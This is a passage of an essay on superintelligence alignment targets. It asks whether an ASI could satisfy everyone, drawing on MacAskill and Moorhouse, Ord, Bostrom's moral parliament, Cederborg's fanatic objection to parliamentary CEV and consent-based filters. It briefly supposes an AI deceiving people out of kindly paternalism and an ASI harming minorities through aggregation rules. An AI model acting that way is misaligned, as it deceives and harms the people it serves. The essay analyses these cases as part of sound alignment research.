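How much wealth helps depends on how a being's satisfaction rises with its resources. If a wish is satiable, satisfaction stops rising once the being has enough. A woman who wants a farm, good health and a few centuries with her friends may have everything she wants with a millionth of what the ASI controls, and a second millionth would not make her more satisfied.

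Someone with an insatiable wish always gains from having more. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for the research organisation Forethought, gives non-altruistic examples. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies, or want more and more shrines to their own image.

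In the simplest case, an insatiable being's satisfaction equals its share of all resources. For n such beings to reach level t, each needs a share of at least t, and shares cannot add up to more than 1. They can all reach t only if

n × t ≤ 1.

Two of them can each reach 0.5, ten can each reach 0.1, and a thousand can each reach 0.001.

Suppose a superintelligence serves 1,000 beings. Ten are insatiable, and the other 990 are each content with a millionth of the total. The 990 together need about 0.1%, so the ten can divide the remaining 99.9%, which gives each of them about 10% of their maximum. If 5% is adequate for them, everyone has enough. If they need 50%, only one of the ten can have it, because two would need slightly more than remains.

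Making the total a thousand times larger would barely change these scores. The 990 would need an even smaller part of it, but each of the ten would still have only a tenth of everything. Growth would help if each of the ten wanted a fixed amount, even one as large as a million stars, but that wish would be satiable.

Logarithmic wishes like those in Drexler's model lie in between. Satisfaction never levels off completely, but a small share of resources provides much of it. Suppose there are 10²⁴ units of resources, and a being's satisfaction is 0 with one unit and rises by 1/24 with every tenfold increase, reaching 1 with all of them. If a thousand beings share equally, each has 10²¹ units and a satisfaction of 21/24, or 0.875. If satisfaction equalled a being's share of the resources, each would have 0.001.

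Whether abundance is enough therefore depends heavily on how many of the included beings are insatiable and how much they demand. MacAskill and Moorhouse think most people's self-interested wishes level off quickly, and that very rich people will spend more and more on whichever wishes level off most slowly. Those could be wishes to help others or wishes for the shrines. They add that reflection with superintelligent help might lead more people to value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. Wealth and reflection are supposed to reduce conflict, but both could then make insatiable wishes more common.

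MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that today's billionaires hold around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. They treat this as a weak sign that greater wealth will not make people much more generous. It may also be a sign that personal wishes are harder to satisfy fully than one would think, but a billionaire might keep his shares only to keep control of his company.

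### Moral trade

People can exchange things other than resources. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) uses the term for trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor but eats meat, mostly because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth the inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

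American voters have made trades of this kind. In the presidential election of 2000, websites such as Nader Trader matched voters in different states. A supporter of the third-party candidate Ralph Nader in a closely contested state would vote for the Democrat, Al Gore, and in exchange a Gore supporter in a safe state would vote for Nader. The swap gave Gore a vote where it might decide the election without reducing Nader's national total, and Nader needed 5% of the national vote to qualify for federal funding. Several sites closed for fear of prosecution, but a federal appeals court later ruled that the First Amendment protects honest vote swapping that involves no money.

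George W. Bush won the election and Nader got less than 3% of the vote, so the traders did not get what they wanted, even though trading had improved their chances.

Ord represents each possible arrangement between two people by a pair of numbers, its value according to each person's moral view. One arrangement is the default, and a trade is possible if another is better than the default by both views. Sometimes no arrangement is. For example, two people could achieve more on a Sunday afternoon by working together, but each would slightly prefer working alone on their own project to helping with the other's. Ord suggests that they take turns if the situation recurs, toss a coin, or work on one person's project while that person redirects some charitable donations to the other's cause.

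These deals all improve on the default but may still leave people with less than enough. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun-control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. They agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, since their donations would have cancelled out. But the bill will still either pass or fail, and one of them will have to live with a law they think is wrong.

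An ASI could check that both sides kept to such trades, as it could with the bargain between Sen's prude and the lewd reader. Victoria also has to trust that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord considers this especially hard to establish, because even Paul may not know what he would have done. An ASI with a detailed model of Paul could tell her whether he would have. It could also spot people who start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay them to stop. And it could check whether a trade that pleases two people makes the world worse in a third person's view.

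But abundance could leave people with less to trade. Paul accepts Victoria's offer because there are poor people for her to help. Once the ASI has ended poverty, her 1% would achieve nothing he cares about. Offering people resources for their own use would have the same problem. If Ben wants only a millionth of all resources for himself, offering him a second millionth gives him no reason to leave Ada's planet lifeless.

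People who already have all they want for themselves can still trade concessions about how they live. A man whose private world has a bullring he seldom visits might close it if a neighbour who hates bullfighting closes a casino that offends him. Such trades could remove many objections between people in separate worlds. They could not remove Grace's objection to Street's Caligula, because he cares more about cruelty than about anything she could give up in return.

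### Joint uses

Trade can also do better than dividing the resources. Suppose two parties share one unit of a resource, and each values its own favourite use at 1 per unit and the other's at 0. If they split the resource equally, each scores 0.5. If there is also a joint use that each values at 0.8 per unit, they can put everything into it and both score 0.8.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "hybrid good" for something that satisfies groups with different values. In their example, one group cares only about bliss and another primarily about wisdom, and the two groups create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

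More generally, if n parties with equal claims each value a joint use at h per unit, the joint use is better than an equal division whenever h is greater than 1/n. The ten insatiable beings get 0.1 each by dividing, so almost any use that all ten value would be an improvement. If they need 0.5 each, they would have to find a single use that all ten consider about half as good as their own favourite, which is likely to be much harder for ten parties than for two.

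Groups that want different parts of the universe can each do well by dividing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that a majority with ordinary ideas of a good society turns the Milky Way into its utopia, while a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, takes every other reachable galaxy. Both groups get very nearly the best future they could hope for, and the utilitarians give up only one galaxy out of billions. People could also make deals if they differ in how soon they want resources or how much risk they will accept.

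As with private universes, the arrangement works only if the majority does not mind what the utilitarians do elsewhere.

### Views that value one exact use

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much less from trade between parties whose wishes are insatiable and highly particular. Two people may agree that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, but disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. If each thinks the other's favourite experience is almost worthless, they will probably find no joint use of resources much better than taking half each. A joint use that each values 51% as much as their own favourite use would be only a tiny improvement.

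Similar views may even be harder to reconcile than very different ones. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and no act of worship can serve both. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

One reply is that few people have such wishes. Most people who want a happy universe would presumably be pleased by many kinds of happiness. That is plausible of people today, but MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that agreement breaks down as technology lets people pursue their values to extremes. People who disagree about what makes life good can work together for a long time on curing diseases, which nearly everyone wants. Once diseases are cured, a life that one of them considers perfect might contain hardly anything another values.

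A better reply is that a being can have an insatiable wish and still regard a modest share as enough. A collector who would always like another galaxy may be content with a thousand. If so, his wish does not prevent everyone from being satisfied.

### Wishes that no payment offsets

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. But museums keep some, and a few private owners are too attached to theirs to sell. He does extremely well from trade if most of the coins are enough for him, but he can't buy them all.

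The reluctant owners may be holding out for a better offer. Psychologists call moral commitments, religious or otherwise, "sacred values" when people refuse to weigh them against money or comfort. In earlier laboratory experiments, mainly with North American students, people reacted angrily when researchers asked them to trade such values for material rewards. But they gave way easily enough in other respects that some researchers called the values "pseudosacred".

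The students had little at stake, whereas Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed people in the middle of a real dispute: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in the study. Some said they would oppose them no matter how great the benefit to their people. The researchers called this group moral absolutists, and it included 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

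The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment, the basic version for settlers had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank in a two-state settlement. The second added a payment from the United States to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third instead had the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. The deals for Palestinians followed the same pattern. Students, for instance, read about giving up sovereignty over East Jerusalem with nothing added, with $1,000 a year for ten years for each Palestinian family, or with a formal Israeli declaration giving up what Israel believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

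The material incentives reduced opposition among participants who were not absolutists, but increased the absolutists' anger and their support for violent opposition to the deal. Atran reports in a 2018 article for the Library of Social Science that such offers can backfire, drawing on research that also included Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on the absolutists. They cut the odds of intense support for a violent response to about a quarter among settlers, and roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among students. The participants did not seem to think the concessions made peace more likely, so they apparently valued the other side's sacrifice itself.

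The experiments are good evidence that a bigger payment can be the wrong way to settle a conflict, but weaker evidence that no settlement exists. The deals were hypothetical, and an enemy's offer of money may look like an insult, an impression that reflection could correct. Ginges and colleagues also measured anger and support for violence, so a milder reaction does not mean anyone found the deal good enough.

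In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Scott Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod suggest several ways to overcome the barriers that sacred values create, including apologies. Ginges and colleagues quote a Hamas spokesman who said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. An apology requires almost no resources, and an ASI that understood both sides might find many concessions like it. But the ASI could not apologise on Israel's behalf. The Israelis would have to mean the apology, and their own sacred values might prevent that.

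### Threats

People can use threats to extract concessions without offering anything in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. Alice can commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

Threats could do enormous damage even if people seldom carried them out. In a footnote to the version of the essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats. If bad things weigh as much as good ones, the value of the future is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, a loss of two percentage points. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, the value is 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, which is worse than an empty universe.

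An ASI could forbid threats, but it would need a way to recognise them. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in the same footnotes that legal systems already ban many kinds of extortion but do not stop Bob from telling Alice he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if this distresses her. They suspect that drawing the line objectively is very difficult, and say they have not studied threats closely.

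Threats are most dangerous if the ASI hands out resources and lets people bargain with them however they like. An ASI that looked for an outcome adequate for everyone could ignore Alice's plan to hurt animals, because she would hurt them only to get Bob's resources, and she may have enough without them. If she were cruel and hurting animals were part of her extrapolated volition, her wish would really conflict with Bob's.

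### The charge of waste

A total utilitarian might object that giving everyone a utopia wastes resources. If a man uses a whole galaxy for golf courses, he uses matter that could have supported happy minds.

If the other people have satiable wishes, this is a small loss. In the group of 1,000, the 990 beings with modest wishes use only about 0.1% of the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend setting aside at least a small fraction of resources for views that are easy to satisfy, because this could give many of them a nearly perfect future while taking very little from anyone else.

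The utilitarian has more to complain about if he is one of the ten insatiable beings and the other nine use their shares to collect galaxies or build shrines. From his point of view, about 90% of the universe is wasted. Each of the others could make a similar complaint. An ASI that gave everything to whoever could produce the most happiness with it would satisfy him at the expense of the other nine. It might do better to look for uses that satisfy several of them at once. For example, the shrine-builder may not mind if the utilitarian fills his shrines with very happy pilgrims.

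## What counts as adequate when someone must give way

Whether an insatiable being has enough with 5% of everything or needs 50% depends on what counts as adequate, not on how much wealth there is. Anyone who claims that a superintelligence could satisfy everyone adequately therefore needs a standard of adequacy. Several standards are plausible, and they give different answers even in simple cases.

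A small version of the alien thought experiment has 1,000 aliens and 10 humans. The ASI can kill the humans, leave them alone, or seal them off in a remote region. Sealing them off takes away some of their freedom and halves the aliens' annoyance. The scores are invented.

| Option | Each alien | Each human |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the humans | 1 | 0 |
| Leave them alone | 0.98 | 1 |
| Seal them off | 0.99 | 0.9 |

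### Four standards

The simplest standard is one fixed level for everybody. The ASI can meet any level up to 0.98 by leaving the humans alone. Above 0.98, no option meets the level for everybody, because leaving the humans alone falls short for the aliens and the other two options fall short for the humans. Levels can also differ between beings. If each alien needs 0.99 and each human needs 0.9, sealing the humans off is enough for all 1,010 beings, but leaving the humans alone is not.

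Somebody also has to set the level of satisfaction that counts as adequate. If each being sets its own, one very demanding being can stop the ASI from satisfying everybody. If an outsider sets it, the ASI has an easier task, but it no longer has to meet anyone's own standard.

Under a different standard, an outcome is adequate if it leaves nobody worse off than the baseline. Without the ASI, the aliens would have left the humans alone, so on one natural reading the baseline is 0.98 for an alien and 1 for a human. Killing the humans and sealing them off both make the humans worse off, so only leaving them alone passes. If the alternative to the ASI were a war that left the aliens at 0.9 and the humans at 0.2, sealing them off would pass too. With a baseline of 0 for everyone, even killing the humans passes, since they get 0 either way.

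This standard also favours people who are already well off. A slave who stays a slave is no worse off than before, while freeing him makes his owner worse off. So the standard permits slavery and forbids abolition unless somebody compensates the owner, as the British government did in the 1830s.

A third idea is that everyone should get a fair share. If that means an equal share of resources, the ten humans would probably do very well on theirs, but no quantity of matter would remove the aliens' annoyance. It could also mean an equal chance of deciding. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, favour proportional chances voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If every alien votes to kill the humans and every human votes to be left alone, the humans survive with a probability of 10/1,010, or about 1%, so an equal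 say does little to protect them. A human's expected score is then 0.0099 and an alien's is 0.9998. If these scores are the fair shares, none of the three options is adequate, because killing the humans gives them slightly less than their share and the other two options give the aliens slightly less than theirs.

Under the last standard, the ASI chooses the option that makes the largest complaint as small as possible. A being's complaint is the gap between the best score any option could give it and the score it gets. The largest complaint is an alien's, at 0.02, if the ASI leaves the humans alone; a human's, at 0.1, if it seals them off; and a human's, at 1, if it kills them. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a related idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where bargainers choose the outcome that minimizes the largest relative concession.

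An ASI can meet this standard in any group, because some option always makes the largest complaint as small as possible. The standard therefore helps an ASI choose between options, but it is nearly useless for testing whether everyone has enough. In Ada and Ben's case, even the option that meets it leaves one of them with nothing they wanted.

### Choosing when not everyone can have enough

If no option is adequate for everyone, the ASI needs an aggregation rule. In the case of the aliens and the humans, three common rules each recommend a different option, or nearly do.

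| Rule | Kill the humans | Leave them alone | Seal them off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of scores | **1,000** | 990 | 999 |
| Best worst score | 0 | **0.98** | 0.9 |
| Largest Nash product, baseline 0 | 0 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | **1.5 × 10⁻⁵** |

The sum depends on how many aliens there are, even if each alien cares no more than before. With fewer than 100 aliens, leaving the humans alone has the largest sum. Between 100 and 900, sealing the humans off does, and beyond 900, killing them does.

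An ASI that looks for the best worst score ignores how many people are on each side. It would leave the humans alone even if there were a trillion aliens. But it can also impose large losses on everyone else for a tiny gain to one person. Suppose Hugo is so melancholy that he scores 0.2 in every outcome except one, where he scores 0.21 but everyone else drops from 0.9 to 0.3. The best worst score is then 0.21, so the ASI would choose that outcome, lowering everyone else's score by 0.6 to raise Hugo's by 0.01. The smallest-complaint standard more sensibly leaves Hugo at 0.2, since his complaint there is only 0.01 and everyone else's at 0.3 would be 0.6.

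The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains over the baseline, now called the Nash product. If one party gains nothing, the product is 0, so with a baseline of 0 the ASI will not kill the humans if any other option gives everybody something. The size of each group still matters. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 raises an alien's factor by about 1%, and a thousand such increases outweigh a 10% cut for each of ten humans. With only 100 aliens, the product would favour leaving the humans alone.

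The product also depends on the baseline. If the humans would score 0.85 without any agreement, sealing them off would gain them only 0.05 each, while leaving them alone would gain them 0.15 and would then have the larger product. So people who agree on Nash's rule could still disagree about what to do with the humans, because they disagree about what would happen without an agreement.

When an ASI can't give everyone enough, the reasonable-sounding rule of giving enough to as many beings as possible can treat killing the humans as no worse than sealing them off. At a common level of 0.985, both options satisfy the same 1,000 of the 1,010 beings, because the humans get 0 if they are killed and 0.9 if they are sealed off, and both are below that level. Adding up how far each being falls short would at least separate the two options, since the total shortfall is 9.85 if the humans die and 0.85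 if they live behind the barrier.

### A parliament of extrapolated people

Yudkowsky's 2004 text doesn't settle on any of these rules. A later version of CEV borrows one from a different problem, that of a single person who does not know which moral theory is true. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggests that this person imagine a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain, trade support and vote. Someone who gives egoism a 90% probability and utilitarianism 10% would mostly please himself, but the utilitarian delegates could, for example, give up their influence on other matters in exchange for some of his income going to research on threats to humanity's survival.

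In Bostrom's version, the delegates believe a lottery will settle the vote, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord explain why one might want this deception. If delegates knew that the largest bloc would win, a bloc with 51% could ignore everyone else. Believing in the lottery gives even a bloc with 90% a reason to look for a compromise, because it sees a 10% chance that the others will get their way.

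In parliamentary CEV, each person's extrapolated volition has a delegate, and the parliament decides what the superintelligence will do. Arbital's entry on CEV presents this as an advantage for minorities with strong preferences. Vegans, for example, would not need to seize control of the process to protect animals. Once there is a superintelligence, few people will get much out of hurting animals, so a small group that strongly objects can use most of its influence to prevent it.

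The ten humans would do worse. Without a deal, their delegates expect them to have about a 1% chance of survival. The delegates could offer to vote for sealing the humans off if nine alien delegates join them. An alien would rather face a 19/1,010 chance of losing 0.01 than a 10/1,010 chance of losing 0.02, so the aliens agree, and the humans' delegates believe they have nearly doubled the chance of survival. But the ASI doesn't actually hold a lottery. Killing the humans gets 991 votes, so the ASI kills them. With more options to vote on, the humans might find something the aliens want badly enough to change their votes, but a minority's safety in a parliament like this still depends on what it has to trade.

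### Cederborg's objection

A much smaller group can do far better if it wants to hurt people. Thomas Cederborg, who also objected to ELYSIUM, demonstrates this with a thought experiment about the parliament in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). He assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so the problem doesn't come from bad extrapolation. A few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the ASI to punish all heretics as severely as possible. They are sincere and would want this even if it gained them nothing in negotiations.

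Suppose the fanatics hold 0.1% of the votes, and the worst punishment a superintelligence could devise would do 1,000,000 units of harm to each victim.

1. Without a deal, the fanatics' delegates vote for the worst punishment. A victim's delegate believes in the lottery and so sees a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000,000, which is an expected loss of 1,000.
2. The fanatics' delegates offer to vote for a lesser punishment instead, one that costs each victim 900, if the victims' delegates vote for it too.
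3. A certain loss of 900 is better than an expected loss of 1,000, so the victim's delegate accepts. The other victims' delegates face the same choice and do the same.
4. The lesser punishment gets nearly all the votes, and the ASI carries it out on 99.9% of the population.

How bad the lesser punishment can be depends on how bad the worst one is. If the worst punishment did 1,000,000,000 units of harm, the victims' delegates would accept one that did 900,000. In Cederborg's illustration, the ASI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that that heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ years. Delegates would vote even for that if the ASI could think of something far worse, and he is confident that it could. One reviewer thought the huge numbers distracted readers, because the same problem could arise among five people dividing cake and spankings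 if one of them were a sadist.

The fanatics also have to want the deal. A fanatic whose satisfaction rose in exact proportion to the victims' losses would prefer an average of 1,000 to a certain 900, so he would turn the offer down. His side would then lose the real vote by 999 to 1. Cederborg's fanatics are willing to trade a small chance of the worst punishment for near-certainty of a lesser one. That preference is natural, but it means that the people with the most power in this parliament are both cruel and willing to bargain.

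The pretended lottery causes most of the damage. If the victims' delegates knew that the most popular option would win, they could vote for something pleasant and ignore the fanatics. But Cederborg points out that any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Newberry and Ord count resistance to fanaticism among the model's advantages, and they may be right in its original setting, where a moral theory cannot gain delegates by assigning extreme stakes to every issue. Cederborg argues that the model works differently with people because many of them believe that somebody deserves to suffer, whereas moral theories seldom call for hurting one another.

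Yudkowsky accepted the objection. In a note added to the Arbital entry in 2023, he supposes that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without a deal, everyone else faces a 99% chance of heaven, worth 1, and a 1% chance of hell, worth −100. The expected value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so their delegates would rather give the 1% the whole future than go without a deal. Yudkowsky calls this more than enough reason not to use the lottery as the baseline. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to build CEV.

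The vegans and the fanatics gain their influence in much the same way, by caring intensely about something and bargaining accordingly. A procedure that gives people more influence for caring intensely does so whether they want to protect someone or hurt someone, unless the designers add a rule about the content of their wishes.

The example also counts against the idea that an outcome is adequate if it leaves nobody worse off than the baseline. The lesser punishment leaves every victim better off than the lottery would, and every victim's own delegate votes for it, but nobody would say that the victims have enough.

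### Consent for wishes about a person

Cederborg traces the problem to how the ASI adopts wishes about a particular person. If Steve is one of 8 billion people, everyone else almost entirely determines what the ASI will want for him. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he proposes a rule that a wish about Steve counts only if it expresses concern for Steve's wellbeing or Steve would approve of the ASI taking it into account. The same rule applies to wishes about everyone else.

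If Fred wants Steve to suffer, the ASI ignores the wish unless Steve approves. The fanatics' delegates can no longer vote for the worst punishment, so they can't use it as a threat to bargain for the lesser one. The rule also protects the humans in the case of the aliens. The ASI ignores the aliens' distaste for humans because the humans would not approve of counting it, so each alien scores 1 in all three options. The sum is then 1,010 for leaving the humans alone, 1,009 for sealing them off and 1,000 for killing them, so even an ASI that maximises the sum leaves them alone.

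Concern for someone's wellbeing is a broad exception to the need for consent. A believer who wants a stranger to rest on the Sabbath because she fears for his soul is concerned for his wellbeing as she understands it, so her wish counts even if he objects. An inquisitor could say the same about burning a heretic to save him from hell, and extrapolation would correct him only if he had his facts wrong. The designers could drop the exception and always require consent, but the ASI would then also ignore a mother's wish for her reckless son to stay alive if he didn't want her to interfere.

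Many wishes concern several people. Grace wants nobody to be cruel, and her wish concerns both Caligula, who would not approve of it, and his victims, who would. Counting it because of the victims seems right, but the rule as stated doesn't specify how to treat a wish that one person it concerns accepts and another rejects. Cederborg presents the rule as a family of possible designs rather than a finished one, and thinks any ordinary reading of it would stop the fanatics.

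Ada's and Ben's wishes are about a planet. The rule counts both, and the conflict remains exactly as it was.

### Other targets with the same problem

The lottery is only one way to let a group decide a person's fate. Cederborg (2025) argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that the same problem arises with any AI built to do what a group wants.

In one of his cases, 51% of people agree about everything, and all of them think it would be mildly nice if the ASI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. The Condorcet criterion, a popular requirement for voting rules, requires that an option win if it would beat every other option in a one-to-one vote. So under any rule that meets it, the ASI hurts the 49%, however weak the majority's preference is. In ordinary politics, a majority that hardly cared would not risk a civil war, but an all-powerful ASI removes that risk.

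Adding up everyone's scores requires putting them on a common scale. One method, which researchers on moral uncertainty have recommended, is to rescale each person's scores so that everyone's have the same variance, a measure of how far scores spread around their average. Cederborg imagines a man who wants exactly one outcome, which we can score as 1, and considers all others equally worthless, which we can score as 0. With a trillion options, his scores have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about a millionth. Dividing his scores by that number, to equalise the variances, widens the gap between his favourite and the rest to about 1,000,000. For an ordinary person who likes half the options and dislikes the other half, the gap is 2. The man therefore outweighs about 500,000 such people, and with about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options he would outweigh 8 billion. A superintelligence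 could easily have that many options, and his favourite might be the worst possible outcome for everyone else.

A proposed fix for the parliament lets delegates vote only for options that make nobody worse off. They then can't vote to torture heretics. But Cederborg thinks this would leave them nothing to vote for. Among billions of people, someone may sincerely believe that an AI that lets heretics go unpunished is wicked, and that a world under a wicked AI is worse than a world with no superintelligence. If one other person refuses to be punished, no option qualifies.

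One reader answered with an example involving nine heretics, one fanatic and 20 cakes. The fanatic gains 1 from every cake he eats and loses 1 from every cake a heretic eats. If he gets 11 cakes and each heretic gets one, he is 2 better off, each heretic is 1 better off, and nobody has hurt anyone. This kind of trade is possible whenever people want things for themselves more than they want others to go without. It does not help with someone who objects to the AI itself, and the reader came to agree that such a person would block every option if the baseline was a world without superintelligence. The reader then proposed a baseline in which the superintelligence exists but does nothing. Cederborg replied that somebody else might not mind an AI that never acts, but find it intolerable for an AI to act and leave heretics unpunished.

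Cederborg also argues that no AI can both do what a group wants and give each person real influence over the wishes about them. In his example, Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants the ASI to change him so that he stops liking it, and everyone, including Dave, feels equally strongly. Cederborg stipulates that nobody values autonomy or majority rule for its own sake. Changing Dave would ignore his say over a wish about him, but if the ASI left him alone, Cederborg thinks nobody could describe it as doing what the group wants.

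The argument depends on what "doing what a group wants" means. Many clubs and countries have constitutions that exclude some decisions from voting, and people still describe them as governing themselves. Cederborg rules out this reply by assuming that nobody in the example wants such a constitution, though real people often do. But he is right that respecting Dave's choice and following the most popular wish about Dave are different aims, and designers have to choose between them. If everyone else can live happily with the sound of Dave's knuckles, leaving him alone is adequate for everybody, and by that standard the example involves no conflict.

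Some people doubt that anyone will build an AI to serve a whole group. One commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* expected that whoever builds a superintelligence would prefer to align it with their own goals. Cederborg hopes that group targets are unlikely, but thinks it unsafe to assume so. A first AI that only follows instructions could later help people build one with a target like CEV, which is the order the Arbital entry envisages.

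### Leaving hostile wishes out

Philosophers and economists discussed which wishes should count long before anyone proposed CEV. John Harsanyi, the economist who wrote about "true" preferences, was a utilitarian, but he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the preferences to be summed. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), he argues that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards each person, and that goodwill towards Fred can't require anyone to help him hurt Steve. Fred remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality doesn't count.

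In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what a person will enjoy or have, from external preferences, which concern what other people will enjoy or have. If people who never swim vote for a swimming pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers' interests count more than once. If racists vote against benefits for a minority, the minority's interests count for less than other people's. Dworkin concluded that counting external preferences, kind or unkind, can undermine the utilitarian promise to treat everyone as an equal. Because elections can't filter out these preferences, he wanted individual rights to protect people from decisions that such preferences probably determine.

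Dworkin's double-counting argument works against adding up people's preferences. It is much weaker if the ASI checks whether each being has enough, because other people's support for the swimmers then doesn't make them count twice. A racist's hostile wish causes a different problem under that standard, since he does not have enough if the minority is treated well.

Robert Goodin's *Laundering Preferences* (1986) recommends filtering wishes before they enter the decision, as well as blocking bad results afterwards. One of his reasons is that people may themselves want some of their preferences left out. A man may have an ugly urge and hope that no one acts on it. Extrapolated volition already leaves out some wishes of this kind, such as Fred's wish to kill Steve.

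The proposals treat the familiar examples differently.

| Wish | Leaving out malice (Harsanyi) | Leaving out wishes about others (Dworkin) | Requiring consent (Cederborg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred wants Steve to suffer | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored unless Steve approves |
| A believer wants a stranger to rest, for the good of his soul | Counted | Ignored | Counted as concern for him |
| A father wants his daughter to be happy | Counted | Ignored | Counted |
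| Sen's prude wants the lewd man not to read, out of disgust | Probably counted | Ignored | Ignored unless the lewd man approves |
| Ada wants a planet to stay lifeless | Counted | Unclear | Counted |

An ASI that ignored all wishes about others would leave out much of what people care about most. The father's wish does no harm, and if his daughter's happiness is a large part of his own volition, an ASI that ignored it would badly misunderstand what he wants. Leaving out only malicious wishes excludes too little, because many people who would make others' lives miserable bear them no ill will. Requiring consent seems the best of the three for most purposes, because it leaves the decision to the person who would have to live with the result, and no one has to judge whether the prude's disgust is malicious.

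Any such list also gives power to whoever writes it, which was Yudkowsky's reason for not letting programmers forbid outcomes in advance. Harsanyi's rule raises the same worry, because programmers could label any wish they disliked as antisocial. A consent rule leaves less to their judgment, although they would still have to define when a wish is about someone and what counts as concern.

### Limits that no volition may override

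Designers could limit what the ASI may do to fulfil people's wishes, rather than filter the wishes themselves. Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a floor of this sort in *Position*, a paper for a workshop on AI and diverse human values. An AI should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the problem people actually have, within constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above this floor, it should adapt to different cultures and values. No amount of popular support justifies breaking a constraint, and the AI should refuse when it can't help without doing so.

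Honesty and lawfulness are useful for almost any goal, so idealised people would probably want them, but Kazeev and Phan do not want to depend on that. An AI built for CEV would deceive people if it concluded that humanity on reflection approved of some kindly deception, whereas their floor of honesty and lawfulness would make it refuse, whatever the extrapolated volition was.

Some people would then go without something they want. A widow might prefer, even after long reflection, never to learn that her husband had been unfaithful, and might want the ASI to assure her that he had been faithful. The ASI could decline to discuss the matter, but it could not give her that assurance. Kazeev and Phan accept such losses. They say a floor rules out a vast range of preferences people actually hold, and they cite surveys in which large populations approve of beating children or of punishing people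 for leaving their religion.

Their floor is also less protective than it first appears. An ASI could punish heretics competently, honestly and under a law its parliament had just passed. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that rules should be predictable and apply to everyone alike, and a cruel rule can meet both conditions. They expect separate safety limits to deal with actions that are lawful but harmful, so those limits, rather than the four parts of the floor, would have to protect Steve. A ban on torture, like the one in Roko's rules for ELYSIUM, would address the problem more directly.

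### Whether exclusion satisfies everyone

A consent rule, a ban on malice or a floor would each make an ASI much safer for Steve, but none of them gives Fred what he wants. Let tᵢ(x) be a being's score when only its permitted wishes count, and sᵢ(x) its score when all its wishes count. Under the consent rule, leaving the humans alone gives every alien a tᵢ of 1, but its sᵢ is still 0.98. If 0.99 is adequate for an alien, each of the thousand aliens gets less than enough by its own standard, and the ASI no longer measures the shortfall.

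A defender of exclusion can argue that sᵢ was the wrong thing to measure. On this view, "enough" means as much as a being can fairly claim from others, and nobody can fairly claim another person's suffering. A fanatic who has health, friends and a galaxy has enough, even if he grieves that heretics go unpunished. There are good moral reasons for this view, and most people would want an ASI to treat fanatics this way. But it makes the claim that everyone can be satisfied partly true by definition. Excluding every wish that conflicts with another would make the claim true of any group.

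The exception is a person who agrees to the exclusion. If Fred would, on reflection, want the ASI to disregard his hatred, then disregarding it is part of satisfying him, and his conflict with Steve is over. Cederborg's fanatics would not agree, because they think sparing the heretics is a terrible wrong. An ASI that spares the heretics has rightly decided that the fanatics must give way.

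## How including animals, digital minds and aliens changes the answer

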